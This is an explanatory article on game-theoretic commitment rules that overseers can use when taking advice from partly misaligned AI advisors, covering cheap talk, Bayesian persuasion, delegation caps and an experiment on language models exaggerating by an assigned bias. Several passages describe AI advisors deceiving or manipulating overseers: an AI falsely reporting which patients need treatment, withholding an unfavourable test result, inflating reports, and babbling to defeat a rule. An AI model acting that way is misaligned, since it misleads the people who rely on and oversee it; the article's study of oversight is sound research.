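# Commitment strategies for overseers who take advice from partially misaligned advisors

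## The overseer, the advisor and what a commitment is

Commitment strategies for overseers are rules that a decision-maker sets before hearing any advice, and keeps to afterwards, to limit how far a better-informed advisor can steer her. The overseer receives the advice and makes the decision. The advisor, here usually an AI system, knows something the overseer does not, which economists call the state. The state is the fact that determines which decision is best, such as whether a proposed software change is safe. Economists have studied this arrangement for decades with lobbyists, brokers and litigators as the advisors, and recent work on AI advisors borrows heavily from that research.

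An overseer could do whatever a better-informed advisor told her if it wanted exactly what she wants, but a problem arises when their goals partly differ. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a medical example. A risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the other 60%. Treating a patient correctly counts as +1, treating one wrongly as −1, and not treating as 0. On her own, the overseer should treat nobody, because treating everybody yields 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. She then gives an AI system access to an attribute that also splits the patients 40 to 60, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

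If the attribute marks exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this, she treats those patients and scores 0.4. The same access to information also lets the AI report falsely that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything she knows and she cannot catch the lie. She then treats the 60% who do not need it and scores −0.6.

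### Two running examples and some vocabulary

In the APPROVAL example, an AI system proposes a change and the overseer approves or rejects it. The change is safe with probability 0.3. The overseer scores 1 for a right decision (approving a safe change or rejecting an unsafe one) and 0 for a wrong one. In the simplest version, the advisor knows whether the change is safe and wants approval either way. The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), where a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3.

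That starting probability is the prior, which is what the overseer believes before any message arrives. Her expected payoff from a decision is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Rejecting gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and approving gives 0.3, so without advice she rejects every change, including the useful ones, and scores 0.7 on average.

The overseer's posterior is what she believes after a message. By Bayes' rule, her posterior that the change is safe is the probability that the change is safe and the message arrives, divided by the probability that the message arrives. For example, if her prior that the change is safe is 0.3 and a test passes every safe change and one unsafe change in seven, her posterior is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7) = 0.75 after a pass and 0 after a fail. If she approves on a pass and rejects on a fail, she scores 0.9. Passes come 40%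 of the time, so her average posterior is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her prior. A message can raise or lower a rational overseer's belief, but her average posterior always equals her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit Bayes' rule puts on what an advisor can make her believe by choosing what she will learn.

The other example, LEVEL, concerns a decision of degree, such as how strict to make a content filter. The state θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The overseer picks a number a and loses the squared distance (a − θ)². Without advice, her best choice is 1/2, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The advisor knows θ and loses (a − θ − b)², so its ideal number is always higher than the overseer's by a fixed bias b, which is 0.1 here. This is the textbook version of the problem, as presented in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture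 4* of a graduate course at MIT.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party gains by changing only its own. In LEVEL, it is not an equilibrium for the advisor to report honestly and the overseer to believe it. When θ = 0.5, the advisor loses 0.1² = 0.01 by reporting honestly and nothing by reporting 0.6. In APPROVAL, if the overseer believed the advisor, it would call every change safe, and she would score 0.3 instead of the 0.7 she would get by ignoring it. So she ignores it, and then nothing it says can help it. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium because the messages carry no information.

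Wolitzky notes that a babbling equilibrium always exists when messages are free and uncheckable, and that nothing better exists when the advisor wants the same decision in every state, as in APPROVAL. A better equilibrium is possible in LEVEL. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that an advisor with a moderate bias can still convey roughly where the state lies, though never exactly. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for problems with many states and many possible decisions, it is NP-hard (as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method) to decide whether any equilibrium gives the overseer more than she could get by ignoring the advisor.

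### Two ways to be partly misaligned

"Partly misaligned" can mean two rather different things, and the choice between them changes most of the results.

On one reading, the advisor has a known bias, meaning the overseer knows that it wants a higher number than she does and how much higher. She can't read the state directly from its reports, but she can reason about which way they are biased and why. An example would be an AI system that reliably overrates its own proposals by an amount she has estimated.

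On the other reading, the overseer does not know how a misaligned advisor will behave. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, suppose that the advisor reports truthfully with a known probability α, the alignment probability. With probability 1 − α it may send any message, and the overseer judges each of her rules by the worst outcome for her that such an advisor could cause. They assume this because users often cannot tell whether an opaque system is noisy, biased or actively harmful, and a rule that holds up against the worst case works without a theory of how the system went wrong. They do not predict that misaligned systems will be this malicious.

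In LEVEL, the two readings lead to very different losses if the overseer simply adopts the number she hears. With an advisor whose bias is 0.1, she loses 0.01 every time. Now suppose the advisor is truthful with probability 0.9 and otherwise names whichever end of the scale is further from the state. She then loses nothing in nine cases out of ten and an average of 7/12 in the tenth, or about 0.058 overall, but a single bad report can lead to a loss of nearly 1. She should therefore discount every report a little if the advisor has a known bias, but be especially wary of extreme reports if it might be hostile. Dworczak and Smolin find that the best rule takes reported beliefs at face value only inside a limited "trust region".

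Real AI systems probably don't fit either description neatly. A system could have a mild bias on most questions and a serious one on a few, and the overseer might not know how large either bias is. Still, many of the cases she might worry about fall between the two models, and there is little reason to use a rule that does badly under both.

### Three kinds of message

The messages available to the advisor matter as much as its goals. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) distinguishes two of the standard cases by which messages are available in each state. In cheap talk, every message is available in every state, so the advisor can write "this change is safe" whether or not it is, without penalty, and nobody can check. Verifiable evidence is a message that the advisor can send only if it is true, or whose truth the overseer can test, such as a proof that she can run through a proof checker. The advisor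 cannot forge such evidence but may be able to withhold it.

In Bayesian persuasion, the advisor chooses in advance what information will be produced, and the overseer sees the result however it turns out. For example, the advisor might design the test suite for a proposed change, knowing that the overseer will read all of the output. It can't lie about the results or hide them, so it can influence her only through its choice of tests.

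*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) fits all of these into one model, which varies whether claims are verifiable and how likely the advisor is to be bound by a communication plan it announced before learning the state. Without commitment, the model gives cheap talk when claims are unverifiable and disclosure when they are verifiable. Full commitment with unverifiable claims gives Bayesian persuasion. In theory, binding the advisor to its plan increases the information transmitted when claims are unverifiable and reduces it when they are verifiable. Laboratory subjects shifted in both predicted directions, but not by the predicted amounts. Some subjects in the advisor's role behaved as though they could not commit even when they could.

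In that experiment, the advisor makes the commitment. An overseer who wants protection has to consider what happens if she commits instead. Wolitzky points out that this changes the problem from cheap talk to what economists call delegation, which allows more outcomes because she no longer has to choose whatever looks best to her after receiving the message.

### Why a rule that looks wrong afterwards can pay beforehand

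A commitment is a rule for using advice that the overseer chooses before the advice arrives and follows even if breaking it later looks better. Following the rule is hard in those cases, but they are the only ones in which she needs it, because in the others she would do the same thing without it.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how giving up options can help, and the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2005) on his award illustrates this with the image of burning one's bridges. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people build houses there anyway, the government's best response is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays. If the government were certain to refuse, nobody would build and it would pay nothing, even though refusing would be the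 wrong choice if the houses were already standing. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

The same logic gives exact losses in LEVEL. Suppose the overseer commits to adopting whatever number the advisor names. The advisor then names θ + 0.1, and the overseer loses 0.01 in every state, compared with 0.083 without advice. If the advisor names 0.6, she can work out that the state is 0.5 and that picking 0.5 would cut her loss to zero, but her commitment requires her to pick 0.6, which she knows is wrong.

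If the advisor expects her to give in, it will name 0.7 instead. She learns to subtract 0.2, it adds 0.3, and she loses the exact reports she needed to make the correction. Without commitment, she can get at most a rough indication of where the state lies, and with a bias of 0.1 her expected loss is then about 0.031. Committing to accept a known error of 0.1 on every decision therefore cuts her loss by two thirds.

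For this to work, the advisor must expect the overseer to keep the rule, because its reports depend on what it expects her to do. She must also actually be unable or unwilling to drop the rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* observes that when policy-makers can go back on their announcements, the public may come to treat those announcements as cheap talk. An AI advisor that can predict its overseer could do the same.

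The overseer does not always gain from commitment, though. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, where the misaligned advisor is purely hostile, the action that her best rule prescribes after each possible message is also the best one given what she should then believe. How much she gains from commitment therefore depends on the kind of misalignment she faces.

### Manipulation and forgone usefulness

Any rule for using advice can fail in two directions, so it takes two quantities to judge one.

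Manipulation is influence that leads the overseer to a decision she would reject if she knew what the advisor knows. An advisor can manipulate her without lying, for example by showing her nine true test results and withholding a tenth that would have changed her mind. An honest mistake doesn't count, because the advisor did not know better either. By this definition, the overseer who adopts θ + 0.1 in LEVEL is manipulated on every decision, yet she is still far better off than she would be alone. Some manipulation can therefore be worth tolerating, depending on how much it harms her.

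Forgone usefulness is the expected benefit of good advice that a commitment makes the overseer give up. Perfectly honest advice is worth 0.3 to her in APPROVAL, where it raises her score from 0.7 to 1, and 0.083 in LEVEL. Committing to ignore the advisor prevents all manipulation but gives up this entire benefit.

The crudest option between the extremes is to limit how many decisions the advisor can influence. In one case that Fudenberg and Liang describe, a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI receives only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest. The AI can then cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated, but it can also do less good. The equivalent in APPROVAL is to follow the advisor on a random tenth of proposals and reject the others.

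| Rule in APPROVAL | Score if the advisor is honest | Score if it calls everything safe | Unsafe changes approved in the second case | Forgone usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the advisor | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0% of proposals | 0.30 |
| Follow it on a random tenth | 0.73 | 0.66 | 7% of proposals | 0.27 |
| Always follow it | 1.00 | 0.30 | 70% of proposals | 0 |

Each step towards trust gains the overseer 0.03 if the advisor is honest and loses her 0.04 if it is not. She therefore gains nothing by following the advice only some of the time. She should always follow it if she thinks the probability that the advisor is honest is above 4/7, and never follow it if she thinks the probability is below 4/7. To do better, a commitment has to block a larger share of the harmful advice than of the useful advice, so it must depend on what the advisor says, what the advisor can prove, or what the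 overseer can check.

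## Cheap talk: what a biased advisor can convey when nothing can be checked

An advisor in LEVEL with any bias above zero cannot credibly report the exact state, because it would always prefer a slightly higher decision. It can be honest only if the next decision up is so much higher that it would rather not have it.

To see how much higher, take two decisions that the overseer makes in equilibrium, a₁ and a higher one, a₂. The advisor prefers whichever is closer to its ideal decision, θ + b. It is indifferent in the state t where t + b lies halfway between the two. It prefers a₂ in every state above t and a₁ in every state below.

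So if the advisor prefers the higher decision in one state, it also prefers it in every higher state. The states that lead to any given decision therefore form an unbroken interval, and a message can convey only which interval the state is in. The decisions must also be at least 2b apart. The overseer's best decision after a message is the average of the states that could have produced it, so a₁ is no higher than t. Since t is b below the halfway point between a₁ and a₂, a₁ is at least b below that point, and a₂ is equally far above it. With a bias of 0.1, at most six such decisions could fit between 0 and 1.

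Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this interval form under standard assumptions about the two parties' preferences. The theorem was right, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof.

### Where the boundaries fall

Suppose the two parties in LEVEL use two messages, "low" for states below 0.5 and "high" for the rest. The overseer would pick 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". But in state 0.45 the advisor wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it says "high", and it does the same in every state above 0.4. If the overseer allows for this, her best decisions become 0.2 and 0.7, and the advisor now prefers "high" in every state above 0.35. The boundary keeps falling until it settles at 0.3, where her decisions are 0.15 and 0.65. In state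 0.3 the advisor wants 0.4, exactly halfway between those decisions, so it gains nothing by moving the boundary further.

The general rule comes from the same indifference. Let a boundary t separate an interval of length ℓ from the next one up, of length ℓ′. All states are equally likely, so the overseer picks the midpoints, t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. The point halfway between these is t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, and it has to equal t + b, so

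ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is thus 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1). Setting this equal to 1 gives

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

The first interval needs a positive length, so N(N − 1) must be smaller than 1/(2b). The largest N that satisfies this is −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. With b = 0.1, N(N − 1) must be smaller than 5. It is 2 for two intervals and 6 for three, so there can be at most two intervals, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7.

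The state falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the overseer's average squared error there is ℓ²/12. Her expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over all intervals. In LEVEL that is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) works out the finest possible intervals for four other biases, as a benchmark for an experiment with language models. The table adds LEVEL and the point at which communication breaks down.

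| Bias | Most intervals possible | Interval lengths | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 (LEVEL) | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

Even with a bias of 0.01, the overseer cannot tell a state of 0.75 from a state of 1. Reports lose the most detail at the top of the scale, because the advisor is always tempted to report a higher state. A low report goes against the advisor's interest, so the overseer can take it more literally.

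This hurts the advisor too. Its expected loss is always the overseer's plus b², for a total of 0.041 in LEVEL. If it always reported exactly and she believed it, it would lose only 0.01. Both would be better off with full honesty, but once the advisor knows the state, it always prefers to exaggerate.

### Babbling and the other equilibria

The formula gives the largest possible number of intervals, but there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number. With a bias of 0.01, there are seven equilibria, with one to seven intervals. The one-interval equilibrium is babbling. The advisor cannot escape it simply by inventing a new message because, as Babichenko and colleagues point out, the overseer would have no basis for interpreting the message and might respond in any way. If an overseer dismisses a strategic advisor's advice, the advisor has no reason to be informative, so the advice becomes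 worthless even if both could have done better.

Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals if they compare equilibria before the advisor learns the state. In that equilibrium, the overseer does better the closer the two parties' preferences are. Because both expect to do best in the most informative equilibrium, there is reason to expect them to play it, but nothing in the model forces them to coordinate on it.

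### Language models as advisors

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the advisor's position in LEVEL, with biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Each prompt gave the model the state, its bias and its preferred outcome, and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one told it that honest communication was important. The researchers tested each combination of model, bias and prompt on the same 200 states. They originally planned 12,000 calls to four models, then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and some further tests, for a total of 39,569 calls. A statistical procedure took the overseer's place, using the logged messages and states to estimate the average state behind each message.

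The models reported the state plus their bias and hardly ever followed the equilibrium. Given a state of 0.50, a model with a bias of 0.08 typically reported 0.58. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of the sum of the state and the bias. An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state.

The researchers sorted states into 20 bins and measured how much of the uncertainty about the state the models' messages removed. The messages removed 96% of it with a bias of 0.01 and about 82% with a bias of 0.12, whereas the most informative equilibrium allows 53% and 18%. The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as that equilibrium allows. These figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its calls. Stressing payoff rather than honesty in the prompt made a negligible difference.

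It is slightly odd to call these numbers "truthful", since each was wrong by the amount of the bias. Each was also what a selfish advisor should tell an overseer who believes whatever she reads. The models behaved as though they had taken only one step of strategic reasoning, without allowing for an overseer who expects exaggeration. But even an overseer who took their numbers literally would have done fairly well. With a bias of 0.12, she would lose about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the equilibrium.

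The reasoning models did better in a further test, where the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has but not where they lie. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

It is less clear whether the models calculated the intervals, since the formula is standard and very likely in their training data. To check, the researchers also ran prompts that stated two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it did some calculation. No other model did so in more than 2%.

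So the models had at least part of this capability and did not use it. That is only mildly reassuring, because using it would not have helped them. The statistical procedure learns what a model's messages mean on average, so a model that reveals everything loses only b², while one that reports intervals also loses from the overseer's errors. With a bias of 0.12, the two losses are 0.014 and 0.050. Telling the models the number of intervals raised their own losses in 29 of 32 cases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also say that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness benefits them.

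The experiment does support the narrower claim that models with a bias written into the prompt are easy to interpret for someone who has seen enough of their past messages alongside the truth. Models whose bias came from training would be harder to interpret, because nobody would have written down its size. If the exaggeration were still constant, an overseer in LEVEL could estimate it without learning any true states. Reports would average 0.5 + b, so 200 of them would usually let her estimate b to within a few hundredths. But she would need to know how the states are distributed, and the method would stop working if the advisor started to adjust to her corrections.

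She also has to interpret the messages correctly. The researchers' original procedure took the first number in each message, so it treated "Interval 7" as the number 7. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 was stating the seven equilibrium intervals almost perfectly, but the procedure classified it as a sender with only two. After correcting the procedure, the researchers found about three times as much information in the same messages.

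### People overcommunicate too

Human advisors also reveal more than they would in equilibrium. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students, mostly undergraduates, play a version of the game in which the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and the overseer chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The advisor wanted a number above the state by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Full honesty is an equilibrium at the smallest bias, because the states are so far apart that any exaggeration would overshoot, while at the largest bias the only equilibrium is babbling.

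| Bias | State and message: predicted correlation | State and message: observed | State and decision: predicted correlation | State and decision: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as predicted, but with every bias above 0.5 they were more informative than equilibrium predicts. The overseers used the extra information poorly, and with biases of 1.2 and 2 their decisions tracked the state somewhat less closely than they would have in equilibrium.

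In a session of 31 rounds with a bias of 4, overseers averaged 65.7 points a round. They would have expected 71.6 if they had ignored every message and 58.2 if they had believed every message. The messages did contain useful information, since the best possible response to them was worth 76.6. An overseer can therefore receive more information than theory allows and still, by trusting it in the wrong way, score lower than if she had ignored it.

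The advisors also differed from one another in ways the averages don't show. Of the 32 participants in that session, two usually told the truth when they were advisors. Eight usually added the bias to the state, much as the language models did, and ten usually sent the highest message whatever the state. Four came close to the best response to overseers' actual behavior, and the other eight fitted no clear type. An overseer facing this mixture can't correct for the bias by subtracting a constant from every message, so people are harder to interpret than the models in the 2026 experiment.

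One possible explanation is that the experiments forced people to send numbers, which encourages exaggeration. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 participants by letting some advisors write free text. They expected this to reduce overcommunication, but it increased. The correlation between the state and the overseer's decision was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Text also raised earnings, but the clearest gain was for advisors in rounds where babbling was the only equilibrium.

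People might also overcommunicate because they dislike lying, but Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, found that the vast majority of strategic truth-telling in their experiment was a best response to the advisors' beliefs. Such truth-telling could disappear when those beliefs change. Cai and Wang saw no clear learning over 31 rounds, but they cite a 60-round experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle (2001) in which participants saw how other pairs had played. Advisors in that experiment gradually revealed less, and overseers became less gullible.

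### Advisors trained on the overseer's decisions

The language models in the experiment had not learned from playing this game. An advisor might behave differently if its training rewarded it for the decisions its advice produced. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated this with two simple learning programs, an advisor and an overseer, that started with no strategy. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. At nearly every level, the programs settled into an equilibrium. Where full honesty was not an equilibrium, the programs generally reached the most or second most informative one. Training on the payoff alone was thus enough to produce the strategic vagueness that the language models did not show.

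Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, reach a different result for an advisor that learns while the overseer always knows the advisor's current strategy and responds optimally. They prove that if the advisor is biased, its behavior never settles down and the interval equilibria are unstable. In their simulations, the advisor sends one message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold it reveals the state almost exactly, but it keeps inflating its reports and the overseer keeps correcting for the inflation. Both parties do better than in the best equilibrium.

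At least two differences between the studies could explain this. Condorelli and Furlan's programs gradually stop experimenting, while Calvano and colleagues' advisor never does, and only Calvano and colleagues' overseer keeps up with every change in the advisor's strategy. Exaggeration would do little harm to such an overseer. In practice, she would more likely lag behind, and while she did, she would take inflated reports too literally.

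Calvano and colleagues also find a problem when the advisor has no bias. The advisor occasionally sends random messages in order to learn, so a sensible overseer moves less than each report suggests. The advisor then does better by exaggerating to compensate, and the most extreme states end up sharing a message. The loss is small in their baseline case, where at least 98% of the possible benefit remains, but discounting the reports of a perfectly aligned advisor can train it to exaggerate.

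## Committing to a rule that limits what advice can change

In LEVEL, the advisor makes its reports vague because it expects the overseer to correct them for its bias. She can remove that reason by fixing a set of permitted decisions in advance and letting the advisor choose among them. The modern theory of such delegation began with Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study an overseer who cannot pay the advisor for good advice, so she can only choose which decisions to permit.

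Committing instead to a formula, such as subtracting 0.1 from whatever number she hears, would not help her. An advisor that knows the formula reports θ + 0.2 and still gets θ + 0.1. Under any formula, the advisor sends the message that produces the decision it likes best, so a rule for using advice is equivalent to a menu of the decisions that some message can produce.

### The best menu in LEVEL

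If the menu contains every number, the advisor always picks θ + b and the overseer loses b². Since its picks are always too high, the natural improvement is to remove the highest ones. Suppose she permits any decision up to a cap c. In states up to c − b, the advisor gets its ideal decision and she loses b². In higher states it picks c, and she loses (c − θ)². Her expected loss over all states is

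b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.

As c rises, this changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Putting that cap into the formula gives a loss of

b² − 4b³/3

for any bias up to 1/2. With a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.9. The advisor gets θ + 0.1 in states up to 0.8 and 0.9 in all higher states, and the overseer loses about 0.0087.

The overseer does worse if she also forbids a range of decisions of width g somewhere below the cap. An advisor whose ideal falls in the lower half of this gap chooses the decision just below it, which helps her, but one whose ideal falls in the upper half chooses the decision just above it, which hurts her. In LEVEL, these effects cancel in her average error, but the errors are more spread out, so her average squared error over the states where the advisor's ideal falls in the gap rises from b² to b² + g²/12.

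Randomizing does not help the overseer either. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano found the cap rule in 1991 by comparing rules without randomness. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved that it remains the best rule when the overseer can also commit to lotteries over decisions. She could lower the decision in low states by a small amount δ and deter exaggeration by making the decisions after higher reports riskier, but the risk would have to extend to every higher state and would harm her more than the reduction helps her.

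The table compares the cap with two alternatives. Ignoring the advisor costs 0.0833 whatever the bias.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss if she always follows the advisor | Loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.10 (LEVEL) | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
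| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, nearly all of the gain comes from following the advisor, and the cap adds little. In 2002, Wouter Dessein compared handing over the decision with only asking for advice. In LEVEL, handing it over gives a smaller loss whenever cheap talk conveys any information. The cheap-talk loss with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3, and with two or more intervals the second term is already at least b², the loss from handing over the decision. The advantage is proportionally largest when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.01, the overseer's loss under cheap talk is about 33 times its loss under the cap.

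The cap matters more as the bias grows. Above a bias of about 0.29, always following the advisor is worse than ignoring it, but using the best cap is still better than ignoring it. At a bias of 1/2, the best cap falls to 1/2. The advisor wants at least 1/2 in every state, so it always picks exactly 1/2, which the overseer would have chosen alone. At this bias and above, the overseer does best to ignore the advisor. Cheap talk stops conveying useful information at a bias of 1/4, so commitment doubles the range of biases at which advice is worth having.

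The cap, like the simpler rule of always following the advisor, works only if the overseer keeps her promise not to correct for the advisor's bias. If she keeps it, the advisor has no reason to exaggerate below the cap.

### What the cap gives up

Most of the remaining loss, 0.008 of 0.0087, comes from the 80% of states where the decision is below the cap and 0.1 too high. The overseer accepts this much manipulation in exchange for exact reports.

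When the cap binds, the overseer loses detail because she makes the same decision in every state from 0.8 to 1. In states above 0.9, that decision is too low for both parties. In state 1, for example, she wants 1 and the advisor wants 1.1, but the rule gives 0.9. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out this feature of caps on single decisions. The loss comes from leaving useful advice unused rather than from manipulation, and it is small in LEVEL. Overall, the cap preserves about 90% of what perfectly honest advice would be worth.

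The states above 0.8 average 0.9, so when the advisor picks the cap, the overseer has no reason to regret her rule. She is tempted to override it only when the advisor picks something lower.

She also has to estimate the bias before she can set the cap. If she sets it at 0.9 and the advisor turns out to have no bias, she loses only 0.0003. If the bias is 0.3, she loses 0.063, which is more than the 0.054 she would lose with the right cap but still less than she would lose alone. If the bias exceeds about 0.35, she would do better to ignore the advisor. A cap therefore still helps if she misjudges the bias moderately, but it does not protect her from an advisor whose goals are very different from what she thinks.

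*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) considers an overseer who can commission a public study of how large the conflict is before she hears the advice. Without commitment, the most valuable finding is that there is no conflict, because the advisor can then be fully honest. If she commits to a cap, small conflicts already do little harm, and the most valuable finding is that the conflict is large, because she learns when to take away the advisor's discretion. In the paper's main example, committing to a cap cuts her expected loss by about 72%, and she then does best without a study. This suggests that an overseer with a limited budget for measuring an AI system's bias should look first for areas where the bias is large.

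A cap is not always the right form of rule. Alonso and Matouschek show that the best menu is a single interval when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned, and *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their test. For each state θ, the test uses the advisor's ideal decision at θ minus the average of the overseer's ideal decisions over all lower states, multiplied by the probability of a lower state. If this product is strictly convex in θ, the best menu is a single interval. In LEVEL the product is θ(θ/2 + b), which is strictly convex.

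With a different distribution of states, a cap may no longer be the best rule. In an example from *Random Cap* (Jia 2026), the bias is still 0.1, but the state is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. In LEVEL's terms, the overseer should permit only the decisions 0.5 and 1. When the state is 0.5, the advisor wants 0.6 but settles for 0.5, and when the state is 1, it wants 1.1 but settles for 1. The overseer gets her ideal decision in both states, whereas under the best cap she loses 0.005 on average.

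An overseer who is new to a domain may know the average state but not how the states are distributed. Jia proves that this overseer should draw the cap at random and announce it before the advisor picks, if the average is above the bias and she judges rules by the worst distribution consistent with that average. A random cap guarantees her more than any fixed cap because no single distribution is bad for all the caps she might draw. If she knew the distribution, randomizing over caps would gain her nothing.

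The overseer may also do better by linking decisions. If she caps two decisions separately, an advisor with a bias of 1/2 or more is useless to her. The 2022 paper on multidimensional delegation finds that a joint menu for both decisions is valuable however large the bias, though the best menu is not simply a cap on their sum.

### An advisor that wants the same thing in every state

The cap works in LEVEL because the advisor there wants different decisions in different states. In APPROVAL the advisor always wants approval, so it picks approval whenever the menu contains both approval and rejection. If the overseer instead commits to a probability of approval for each message, the advisor sends whichever message makes approval most likely. It is willing to tell the truth only if every message gives the same chance of approval, and then its message cannot help the overseer.

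Commitment can still help if the two parties have different attitudes to risk. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who assigns a bank a score between 0 and 1. The auditor earns the score itself if the bank has high standards and 1 minus the score if it does not. The bank wants a high score but dislikes risk, valuing each score at its square root. Suppose the bank has high standards with probability 0.3. Without any report, the auditor gives it 0 and earns 0.7 on average. Under the best rule the auditor can commit to, it responds to a report of high standards with a gamble that gives a score of 1 with probability 0.21 and 0 otherwise, and to a report of low standards with a certain score of 0.046. The bank values the two equally, so it has no reason to lie, and if it reports truthfully, the auditor earns about 0.73 on average.

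However, the bank may just as well be untruthful. If it picks its reports at random, the auditor must still follow the rule and earns at most 0.68 on average, less than if the auditor ignored the bank. Iakovlev shows that this problem arises whenever the advisor's payoff does not depend on the state. Under full commitment, such an advisor can always report at random, so the overseer cannot guarantee herself more than she would get with no advice.

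The objection does not apply to the cap in LEVEL. There the advisor strictly prefers to reveal the state whenever its ideal decision is below the cap, so babbling would hurt it.

Iakovlev's remedy is a rule that binds only some of the time. In his simplest example, the state is either low or high, and the decision is a number from 0 to 1 that the advisor always wants to be as high as possible. When the overseer is free to choose, she picks 0 if she is sure the state is low, 1 if she is sure it is high, and something in between if she is unsure. She commits to a rule of choosing 0 when the advisor reports "low" and 1 when it reports "high", but the rule binds with probability one half. The advisor reports without knowing whether the rule will bind.

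The advisor will use both messages only if they are equally good for it. Saying "high" gains it half a point from the rule, so saying "low" must gain it half a point from the overseer when she is free. She must then choose 1 after "low" and 0 after "high", which she will do only if she is certain that "low" means the state is high and "high" means the state is low. So in the only equilibrium where the advisor uses both messages, it reveals the state perfectly, but in reverse.

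Even with this information, the overseer can do worse under the rule than if she ignored the advisor. Suppose the state is high with probability 0.3 and her loss is the squared error, as in LEVEL. When the rule doesn't bind, she loses nothing, but when it does, she always makes the worst possible decision. Her average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.21 if she had ignored the advisor and chosen 0.3.

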